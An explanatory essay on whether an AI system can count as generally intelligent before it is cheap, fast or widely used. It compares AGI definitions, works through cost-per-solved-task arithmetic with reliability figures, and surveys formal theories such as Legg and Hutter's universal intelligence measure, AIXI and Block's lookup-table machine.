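# Whether an AI system can be generally intelligent before it is cheap, fast or widely used

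## The question and its terms

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Definitions differ on how well it must do them, and on whether it must also be affordable and in use, so people looking at the same software disagree about whether AGI exists. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, were already AGI in a crude early form, much as the ENIAC of 1945 was a general-purpose computer. They acknowledged that the models invented citations and got simple sums wrong. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, answered that breadth is not enough if a model can write code or do mathematics but does not reliably get it right. People also disagree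 about whether cost and speed matter. If a machine could do an accountant's whole job but cost ten times an accountant's salary, some people would call it generally intelligent and others would not.

### Six things that "works" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "works", which people use for at least six properties of a system: generality, performance, reliability, speed, cost and number of users. A system can do well on any one of them and badly on others. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, including tasks its makers did not plan for. Performance is how well it does a given task, usually compared with skilled people. Reliability is how often it succeeds on repeated tasks of the same kind. Speed, cost and number of users have roughly their everyday meanings, though cost needs a more careful definition.

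An AI system can have high performance with little generality, or the reverse. Morris and colleagues rated Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as a "virtuoso", at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but it played only chess. They classed the 2023 version of ChatGPT as general but put it at the lowest AI level for performance, "emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.

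The clearest numbers on reliability come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), for which Li, Ko and colleagues built 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding part of an order, and ran each model twenty times on each one. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Claude Opus 5, the best model on a single try, solved 47.5% every time. Their single-try scores were closer, at 51.7% and 66.5%, so someone choosing between them after one run each could easily miss the difference in reliability, which matters most to a business.

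Two AI systems can complete the same share of tasks at different speeds. In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) compared OpenClaw and NanoBot, two agent systems that let a language model use tools and carry out a task in many steps. Both fully completed 26% of a closely monitored set of 23 prompts, but OpenClaw typically took about three times as long, and its peak memory use was about nineteen times as high. The sample is small, and the two systems were equal only in full completions, since NanoBot did better on partial ones.

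The cost of a correct answer also varies widely between models. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) estimated the expected price of a correct two-digit addition at about $0.00005 with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and about $0.019, roughly 400 times as much, with OpenAI's o1, which works through long chains of reasoning before it answers. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) describes how a provider running a single model can generate text faster for each user at a higher cost per token (a fragment of text about the size of a short word).

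The number of users may be a poor measure of any of this. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, of whom only about 50 million pay. Free access accounts for much of that audience. Conversely, a chip shortage can keep people from using a system that they want and could afford.

### Making a model and running it

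"Cost" covers both training cost, which a developer pays once to create a model, and inference cost, which a provider pays each time somebody uses it. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and two cents per question to run. The training cost works out at 50 cents per question over a billion questions and half a cent over a hundred billion, but the inference cost stays at two cents per question. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) makes this point about embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. It says their training cost per query becomes negligible at scale, while a language model's inference cost recurs in full.

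Company accounts show both the one-time cost of developing AI systems and the cost of serving users, though they don't separate the two cleanly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at least $5.93 billion of the total went on training, research and internal use. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, gives figures from press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. Epoch AI also finds that final training runs, which produce the released models, are a small fraction of R&D computing, so the price of a final run understates the one-time cost of developing a model.

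*Inference economics of language models* reports that the total cost of running models has grown to match, and in some cases exceed, the cost of first training them. This does not contradict Anthropic's accounts, because a model's running costs accumulate for as long as people use it, whereas a company's half-year accounts also include spending on models it has not yet released. Use can also grow quickly, and OpenAI's bill for running its models quadrupled in 2025 as demand exceeded its expectations, according to the internal documents described in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

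Whether an existing model is too expensive to use depends mostly on the cost of inference. But the price buyers pay differs from the provider's cost. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on serving customers, whereas in the first half of 2025 its revenue barely exceeded its serving costs. A model's price can rise or fall for commercial reasons while the computation stays the same.

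### The cost of a solved task

The price of one attempt is still not the price of a finished piece of work, because some attempts fail and somebody has to find out which. Let an attempt cost c, let checking it cost v, and let it succeed with probability p. The buyer pays c + v for the first attempt whatever happens. With probability 1 − p the attempt fails and the buyer is back at the start, facing the same expected cost E as before. So E = (c + v) + (1 − p)E, which rearranges to

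E = (c + v) / p.

Erol and colleagues use the version without checking, c/p, and compare it with the price of hiring a human expert. They also note that when p = 0, the expected cost is infinite, however cheap the attempts are.

Suppose an attempt costs c = $30, checking it costs v = $20, and a human charges $120 for the task. If half of all attempts succeed, a solved task costs $50 / 0.5 = $100, so the machine is cheaper than the human. If only a quarter succeed, a solved task costs $200 and the human is cheaper, although each attempt costs the same as before. The two cost the same at a success rate of about 42%. Halving the success rate raises the cost of a solved task as much as doubling the price of both the attempt and the check.

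A buyer can try the machine once and, if it fails, pay the human $120 instead of retrying. The last column below gives the expected cost of doing this.

| Success rate | Expected attempts | Retry until solved | Try once, then hire the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | $56 | $62 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $100 | $110 |
| 0.25 | 4 | $200 | $140 |
| 0.1 | 10 | $500 | $158 |

Giving up early limits the loss from a poor model but does not turn it into a gain. At a 25% success rate, the buyer would have done better to hire the human from the start.

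Even if computation were free (c = 0), the 25% model would still cost $80 per solved task, all of it for checking, and below a success rate of one in six the checking alone would cost more than the human's fee. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. In this OpenAI study, models did tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals compared the results with an expert's. A task took the expert 404 minutes on average and cost $361, while reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. Dividing the human's cost by the model's makes GPT-5 474 times cheaper, at about 76 cents an attempt. But reviewers preferred its work only 39% of the time, and with review and retries included it was only 1.63 times cheaper. GPT-4o, an older model with a win rate of 12.5%, went from 5,172 times cheaper to nearly twice as expensive as the human.

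Those figures are somewhat harsh on the models because a tie counts as a failure, the success rate stays fixed even as the user learns what to ask for, and review of the human's work is not counted. Newer models may well do better, but someone would still have to review their work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review time alone caps GPT-5's speed-up in this workflow at 3.6 times, even if every deliverable were perfect.

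### Where the formula breaks

The formula assumes that retries are independent, that the buyer notices every failure, and that failures do no harm. All of these are questionable.

Independence fails in an instructive way. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on spending a fixed inference budget well, gives each problem its own probability of success, smaller for harder problems. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.9 and the other half p = 0.1. The average is 0.5, which suggests $100 per solved task. But the easy half costs $56 each and the hard half $500, so the true average is $278. (Trying once and then hiring the human still costs $110 on average, so this error bites only those who keep retrying.)

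Real models do seem to be uneven in this way. Claude Opus 5 succeeded twenty times running on nearly half of the tasks that Li and colleagues set. If it had the same independent 66.5% chance on every task, it would have done so on only about three in ten thousand. So there must be many tasks that it almost always gets right, and others where trying again is mostly a waste of money.

The harm from unnoticed failures is harder to estimate. In the office tasks, many failed runs ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the records, and an agent could update the wrong record and still report success. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) assigns a separate penalty to a wrong answer that passes as right, and the best number of retries depends on the size of that penalty. Lijo proposes asking how much harm, measured in minutes of work, an undetected error would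 have to do before it outweighed the time the tool saves. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, the answer is 600 minutes per error. A wrong colour on a slide would do far less harm than that, but a wrong figure in a board paper might do more.

The effort spent on checking also depends on how much the checker trusts the work. In a small experiment by Lijo, an AI model reviewed briefs that another had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment covered only one AI reviewer and no people, but it shows how v can be low because the reviewer skipped checks, leaving someone else to deal with the errors later.

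Harm is the simplest to add. Retrying until success means (1 − p)/p failures on average, which is one failure at p = 0.5 and three at p = 0.25. If each failure does h dollars of damage, the average total rises by h(1 − p)/p dollars. In the example with p = 0.5, any damage above $20 per failure eliminates the machine's advantage. Li and colleagues reset their simulated records before each attempt. A hotel or an insurer usually can't reset its records, and a second attempt may have to begin by undoing the first. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave catastrophic mistakes out of their cost figures, although reviewers classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

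### Two readings of a demonstration

An observer who sees a system do something impressive once might conclude that it can do this kind of task, but only at a price, speed or failure rate that nobody would accept in daily use. The observer might instead conclude that the system lacks the ability, and that the demonstration only appeared to show it.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were confident that AGI had arrived, but they give good examples of the second. A person who passes a well-made law exam can usually do a range of related work, but a developer may have tuned a model to the exact types of question on the exam, in which case its pass is much weaker evidence of wider ability. Older chatbots such as Mitsuku occasionally fooled human judges by changing the subject and repeating a coherent passage of text, and making Mitsuku a thousand times cheaper would not have improved its conversation.

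On the first reading, p in the formula is above zero on the tasks that matter, but c, v or the failure rate is too high. Cheaper chips, better software or easier checking could make such a system useful. On the second reading, p is close to zero on tasks that differ from the one demonstrated, and lower prices would not help. New tasks of the same kind are therefore a better test than repeating the original demonstration, and the total number of attempts matters as much as the best attempt.

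Some cases fall between the two readings. Someone who selected only the good runs could show Qwen3.8-27B completing nearly nine in ten of the office tasks. The tasks typically require several correct actions in a row, so luck is a poor explanation and the model surely has some ability. But selecting those runs took an automatic checker that was part of the test, not the model, and the same ability would be much less useful in an office without one. Both readings can also be true of one system, on different tasks. We will use this distinction to sort the later evidence, from early computers to today's price records and workplaces.

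## Whether definitions of general intelligence count cost and use

A hypothetical AI system might do any desk job as well and as reliably as a skilled adult, but cost $10,000 and take ten hours for each hour of human work it replaces. It would need nearly three days and about $67,000 to do the average GDPval task, for which an expert cost $361. Some published definitions of AGI would include this system and others would exclude it, mostly for reasons other than the quality of its work.

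A machine that takes ten minutes to give an answer a person gives in one can't staff a helpline or interpret at a live meeting, so "any desk job" has to mean any desk job whose result can wait. Slowness matters less on long projects because the machine can work through nights and weekends. A job that fills a person's 40-hour week would take the machine 400 hours, or about 17 days, which is only about 2.4 times as long in calendar time.

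### Generality first, improvement later

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have to count the invented system as generally intelligent, since they already count much weaker ones. They consider a system narrow if its makers decide in advance which tasks it will do and train it for those. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments. A model trained on many tasks still isn't general in their sense if engineers chose all of the tasks.

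Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that language models escaped this limit. One model covers a very wide range of topics, dozens of languages and often images as well as text. More importantly, a user can describe a new task in a prompt, with a few examples or none, and the model will attempt it without further training. They conclude that these models perform competently at nearly any information task that people can do, as long as someone can pose it in ordinary language and measure the result. Because they consider generality the key property of AGI, they hold that AGI has arrived.

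Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the models, with their obvious faults, to ENIAC. ENIAC could follow sequential, looping and conditional instructions, which gave it a generality that earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer lacked. Later computers far exceeded its speed, memory, reliability and ease of use, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect AI to improve in the same way. They think fixing every fault, including those that people share, would take a superintelligence. They don't list cost among the improvements, although it would fit there. The writer Robin Sloan made a similar case in a January 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes. Sloan argued that AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaFold each had a particular purpose, whereas training on huge libraries of text produced models with a vast range of uses.

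The comparison with ENIAC suits the invented system better than it suits the chatbots of 2023. A slow computer running a correct program still gets the right answer, but waiting longer doesn't correct a chatbot's wrong sum. So people don't have to revise their view of what a machine could do before when it becomes faster or cheaper, but they might when it becomes more reliable, because the earlier version may have lacked part of the ability.

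### Breadth with performance

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) and the computer scientist Ernie Davis denied that the models of the time were competent. Those models could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or write a biography without making things up. Marcus and Davis thought they also could not competently cross-examine a hostile witness or take in a full-length book. In their view, unplanned usefulness proves little, because the World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers and turned out to be good for shopping, yet nobody calls it an AGI.

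The comparison with the Web seems weak to me, because people use the Web to do tasks, while a language model does at least some of them itself.

Marcus and Davis's other objection is stronger. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the most important parts of AGI already existed, and Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can know which parts are most important before the whole thing works. Their main complaint was unreliability, which still has some merit because the best model in the office tests described earlier succeeded on all twenty runs for fewer than half of its tasks.

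Morris and colleagues took a middle position. They require performance as well as generality, and they grade performance by level. They put the ChatGPT of 2023 at the "Emerging" level. The next level, "Competent", means performing at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. These tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. "Expert" starts at the 90th percentile, and above it is "Virtuoso", where they put Deep Blue. They thought the leading language models of the time were already Competent at short essays and simple coding. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at the Emerging level, so the two groups mostly disagree about where on the scale the name AGI should begin.

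The hypothetical system would be at least a Competent AGI under the definition by Morris and colleagues, which sets no limit on a system's price. No public system had reached that level when they wrote.

### Potential, not deployment

"Levels of AGI" lists "Focus on Potential, not Deployment" among its six principles for defining AGI. Under this principle, a system that demonstrably performs the required tasks at the required level should count as AGI, whether or not anyone has released it. The paper contrasts a definition based on whether AI has replaced a certain share of workers, which can only be checked by putting the AI to work, with one based on whether it could replace them, which a good test is enough to establish.

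One argument against including deployment in the definition of AGI is that it brings in hurdles that aren't technical, such as law, social acceptance, ethics and safety. Suppose one country lets an AI system practise medicine and its neighbour forbids it. If AGI required deployment, the same software could be an AGI in only one of the two countries. A developer might also keep a dangerous system locked away, but it would be just as capable. Leaving deployment out of the definition also lets testers examine dangerous abilities in a closed environment.

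These are good reasons for ignoring a legal ban, but they don't obviously apply to a price of $10,000 an hour, which may come from a technical limit such as the amount of computation each answer needs. Morris and colleagues don't say whether price and speed count as part of deployment, and so should be ignored, or as part of performance. The wording of the principle favours ignoring them, because the hypothetical system can demonstrably do the work.

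Another passage in the same paper, however, suggests that practical limits can affect a system's rating. Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, was at the Expert level in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures. They wanted benchmarks to measure deployed rather than idealised performance. By the same reasoning, a system whose best work costs $10,000 an hour might deserve a lower rating, based on the work people can afford. Speed could also matter, because they would rule a system out if it couldn't do several tasks that people typically can. A tester who chose phone calls and live interpreting would fail the invented system for being too slow, however good its language was.

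"Levels of AGI" predicts that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid social change once achieved". A system that cost $10,000 an hour to use probably wouldn't have that effect, so the prediction depends on price even though the definition doesn't include it.

*The Relativity of AGI* takes this kind of problem as a reason to reject "human-level" as a theoretical definition.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people vary too much to serve as a reference point, and that nobody has fixed the resource budget for comparing a machine with them. The budget does affect the result. If a person and the hypothetical system each have one calendar week for a 40-hour report, the system completes about 17 hours' worth of the work. With three weeks it finishes, and the two reports are equally good. But this seems a reason to state the budget, or to give scores at several budgets, rather than to abandon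 the comparison.

### Definitions with speed, price or profit in them

The earliest known definition of AGI counts speed. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on military technology and international security. As quoted in *AGI*, a short guide from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, Gubrud's AGI systems "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". They can also reason with general knowledge and are usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The invented system is too slow to meet this definition, and an officer who needs a decision within the hour could not use it.

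Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book, which described systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve ones they didn't know about when they were created. That description does not include speed or use. Legg also co-wrote both Google DeepMind papers discussed here.

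OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" could refer to the quality of the work alone or also take price into account. The invented system only equals a skilled adult, so it fails either way. A slightly better version would pass only if price is left out. Morris and colleagues match the charter's definition to their Virtuoso level, which suggests that they read it as being about quality. They also object that economic value leaves out abilities with no clear price, and that a system has to be in use before anyone can realise its value.

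AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, explicitly includes cost by asking about machines that do the work both better and more cheaply than people. *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, defines its "superhuman coder" partly by how fast it works and how many copies can run. The number of copies depends largely on cost. If a hypothetical system cost $10,000 per hour of work, a developer with $1 billion a year could buy 100,000 hours, about as much work as 50 full-time employees do.

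Other definitions depend on economic outcomes, such as METR's examples of $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. The profit figure comes from a December 2024 TechCrunch story about a financial definition that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly shared. Even if half of the invented system's price were profit, its owner would have to sell 20 million hours of work to make $100 billion, and customers could instead hire GDPval's experts for about $54 an hour. Profit is also a poor sign of generality, because a company could earn it from a narrow product, or fail to earn it from a general system because it spent heavily on research.

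The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a smaller test of the same type for what he calls "artificial capable intelligence". An AI system gets $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. If the invented system had to pay for its own computing, it would spend the full $100,000 on ten hours of work. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig doubted that being capable is the same as being good at making money. This case supports their doubt, because a cheaper system with worse judgement might well do better on the test.

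### Mental tests for machines

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten components based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human mental abilities drawn from a century of test results. The components include reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to be an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, and both scored 0 for long-term memory storage.

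The score doesn't include price, but it does include speed. The speed tests cover skills such as reading, writing, simple arithmetic and reaction time. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed because tests of human ability do. A very slow system would also lose points elsewhere, since the test of spoken conversation penalises long delays and one of the memory tests requires ideas in quick succession. The invented system might therefore score a little under 90, far above GPT-5 but short of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly don't offer the score as a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion.

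How much it should count is debatable. Marcus, in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, calls some of the weightings fairly arbitrary, although he helped to write the paper. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a severe weakness in one area should pull the total down by more than its share, and varies an exponent p in the average to show the effect. The standard formula for an average of this kind, over ten component scores x₁ to x₁₀, is

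M = ((x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give a larger penalty for uneven scores. If a system scores 100% on nine components and 10% on speed, its ordinary average is 91%. As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is 79%. At p = −1 it is 53%, which is lower than GPT-5's ordinary average.

The case for the harsher averages is that an extreme deficiency in one area usually causes people serious difficulty in daily life. I expect a machine with no long-term memory would similarly struggle at most jobs.

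 It carries over less well to a slow machine, which could still prepare a perfect tax return if the client started early enough.

Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties. They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and report the share of people it beats on each faculty. They don't count speed as a faculty because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. They still want testers to measure it throughout, since a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Measuring speed separately seems better, because the same model gives the same answers sooner on a faster chip, and a single score that included speed would make that look like a gain in intelligence.

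They don't treat price in the same way, although their method gives them a reason to. They propose testing the whole system, including its tools and its harness, the software that feeds the model tasks and carries out its actions. A harness that ran the model a hundred times and kept the best answer could raise the score and multiply the cost, and a reader who saw only the score would not know about the added cost.

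### The Nature comment and its critics

Chen, Belkin and colleagues went further than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in a 2026 comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argued that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, meaning those people use to judge one another. Johnson, in the University of California's account of the comment, describes three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, and revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that the models have reached the first two and that few humans reach the third. If they are right about the olympiads, Marcus and Davis's examples from arithmetic are out of date.

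On Johnson's account, they also regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not part of what it is. They complain that industry leaders set standards by profitability and demand perfect reliability or instant learning, which nobody asks of a person. The complaint about perfection is fair, but employers do ask people for ordinary reliability, and someone can ask the same of a machine without confusing intelligence with profit.

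Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument about the enormous amount of data that models need in training. The argument is that a chess master who took ten years to get good plays just as well as one who took a single year. François Chollet, by contrast, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. The chess example works for training, because learning slowly doesn't make a player's moves worse, but it doesn't work for a player who needs ten times as long for every move. Such a player might do well at correspondence chess but would lose on time in most tournaments.

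Kenny Easwaran, one of the philosophers who replied at Daily Nous, made a similar point about speed. If intelligence means behaviour that suits the circumstances, it presumably includes acting in time. A universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other, usually runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates, and Easwaran thinks this could make it much less intelligent. Tim Maudlin objected instead that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent at all. The usual reply is that the table would have to be bigger than the visible universe, but Maudlin, like Chen and colleagues, thinks practicality is irrelevant to what intelligence means.

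*Turing cycles* (2026) notes that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The difference matters because people expect different things from the two. They may picture a generally intelligent machine as a good conversation partner, but start to worry about their jobs if they hear that AGI has arrived.

### One system under each definition

The table assumes that the invented system can learn new desk jobs as a skilled adult would, and that it works without constant supervision.

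| Definition | Is the invented system an AGI? | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | It is general |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, at least Competent | Skilled-adult performance on most cognitive tasks, unless the tests include enough live ones |
| Gubrud, 1997 | No | Slower than a human brain |
| OpenAI's charter | No | Equals people but doesn't outperform them |
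| Reported Microsoft–OpenAI threshold | No | Too few customers at that price |
| AI Impacts | No | Neither better nor cheaper than people |
| *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder | No | Too slow, and too expensive to run in large numbers |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, but close | Loses most of the points for speed |
| Burnell and colleagues | No single verdict | Strong on the ten faculties, with poor speed reported separately |
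| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Speed and profitability aren't part of intelligence |

If the system worked at human speed but still cost $10,000 an hour, it would meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and probably Gubrud's, but it would be no closer to the profit threshold. If it stayed slow but cost $20 an hour, it might make a great deal of money and still fail both of those definitions. In practice, a provider can often make a system faster at a higher cost, or cheaper at a lower speed.

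*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares how several families of definitions classify systems, identifies another gap in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. They don't say whether performing well when prompted is enough, whereas OpenAI's charter requires high autonomy. A system that did excellent work but waited for instructions at every step could therefore qualify under their definition but not under OpenAI's, whatever its price.

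### What the definition is for

People who forecast wages or economic growth have a good reason to include cost in the definition of AGI. If AGI includes a system that costs $10,000 an hour, economists can infer very little from its arrival, because no firm will use it to replace an expert who costs $54 an hour. METR says that the effect on jobs depends partly on adoption and regulation, and price strongly affects adoption.

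The drawback of including cost in the definition is that a system can gain or lose AGI status without changing. At $30 an hour, it would undercut the experts in GDPval but not equally good workers elsewhere who charge $10, so it would be an AGI in one labour market and not in another. A provider could also make the system qualify by selling it at a loss, then disqualify it by raising the price. This is tolerable in a forecast, where the forecaster wants to know whether a system will be cheaper than local workers, but it is a strange way to describe what a machine can do.

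Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that AGI is not a milestone, because economic effects depend on diffusion and don't follow automatically once a system reaches some level of ability. If they are right, adding a price limit to the definition only slightly improves the forecast. A $20 version of the invented system would still need customers who trusted it, could check its work and were allowed to use it.

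Including a price limit in a definition of AGI can also mislead people who care more about danger than economic growth. METR lists expert guidance on biological weapons among the risks of AGI. A group that could not recruit an expert might pay $100,000 for ten hours' worth of advice, and a four-day wait would hardly matter. Anyone relying on such a definition would conclude that AGI had not arrived, even though a system with this dangerous ability was already for sale.

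So whether to include cost depends on what the definition is meant to predict, and the answer leaves open what the system can do.

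## What theories of intelligence say about limited resources

Many of the definitions above don't make clear whether the resources a system uses matter. Mathematical definitions do, because the formula either includes computation or omits it. Theorists disagree about whether it should be included.

### A score with no term for computation

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compare definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and settle on one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turn it into a formula. The agent is whatever is taking the test, and an environment is anything it can interact with, such as a maze or a game of chess. The two take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's score is

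Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ.

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that picks an action for any history of the interaction so far.
- μ is one environment. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

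The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, a sensible person would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess takes many bits to describe and the machine can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards in the past would score higher.

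*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter also concede that changing the reference computer used to measure complexity can reverse the ranking of two agents.

No term in the formula measures the agent's computation. K applies to the environment's program, and V depends only on which actions the agent chooses. The agent and the environment take turns, so the agent can take as long as it needs to choose each action. The invented system from the previous section, which costs $10,000 and takes ten hours for each hour of human work, would therefore score the same as a cheap, fast system that gave identical answers.

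Legg and Hutter defend this omission, calling resource limits in a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited computing power is unavoidable, every real agent already faces it and the definition needn't mention it. If the discovery of a vastly more powerful way to compute removed the limit, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They still regard efficiency as a key goal for engineers.

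The rat example is a good argument against ranking minds by how few resources they use. The claim that a definition of intelligence doesn't need to include resource limits is weaker, because a definition that ignores them can give its top score to a system nobody could build.

One kind of efficiency, learning speed, does affect the score, because slow learners miss rewards. Suppose an environment offers a reward of 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, and so on. An agent that immediately works out how to earn these rewards collects 1 in total, while one that spends four turns learning how collects only 1/16.

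### The best possible agent cannot run

Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest score. At each turn it considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and gives the simpler ones more weight. It then works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) claims that AIXI could learn any learnable task, but calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

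AIXI can't run on any computer because no program can work out K in general. Finding the shortest program that produces a given result means testing all the shorter ones, some of which run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Some quantities that a computer can't calculate outright are still "limit-computable", meaning that a program can keep improving its guess until it settles on the right value, though nobody can tell when it has. The 2012 paper described AIXI as limit-computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that the standard version isn't limit-computable, but a version that comes within a small margin of the best expected reward is. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the score itself has a similar problem, which makes it hard to build a practical test from it.

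*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, a computable substitute for AIXI that is no more usable in practice. AIXItl does at least as well as any other agent limited to programs of length l and running time t, but its own computation time is of the order of t × 2^l. If t is a millionth of a second and l is 100 bits, about the length of a 12-character password, this is roughly 40 million billion years. Ten more bits would multiply it by about a thousand.

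### A machine with every answer stored

The idea of the look-up table that Maudlin used in his argument goes back at least to 1956, when the computer scientist John McCarthy mentioned it. The philosopher Ned Block worked it out in 1981. His paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine meant to pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The machine's programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks all make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line.

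Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Legg and Hutter disagree. They don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it scores well across a wide range of environments.

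Suppose the table covers conversations of 1,000 characters, or fewer than 200 words, written using only the 26 letters and a space. It would need 27^1000 entries, or about 10^1431. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10^80 atoms, so even with one entry per atom, the table would need the atoms of about 10^1351 universes. A single universe would have room only for a table of conversations of 55 characters, about one short sentence.

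Most of those strings are gibberish, so a table that leaves them out could be smaller. English carries about one bit of information per character for a human reader, which suggests roughly 2^1000, or 10^301, plausible texts of this length. Block also describes a version that stores just one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half the characters, that table needs about 10^150 entries, which is still far too many to store.

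Block knew that the machine was physically absurd, since he estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 strings. He replied that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because he was attacking a definition that equated intelligence with behaviour. That reply is fair against such a definition, but the size of the table matters a great deal for systems that somebody might build.

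McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the table is as stupid as it seems. He imagines scientists writing a program that models a human mind, running it in advance on everything a judge might type, and storing the replies in a table. The table would be an optimised version of the program, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too, since the thinking would only have happened earlier. The table needs very little computation for each answer, but building it takes an enormous amount of computation and memory. A method that uses little computation per answer may therefore still use a lot of resources overall.

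### Speed and growth

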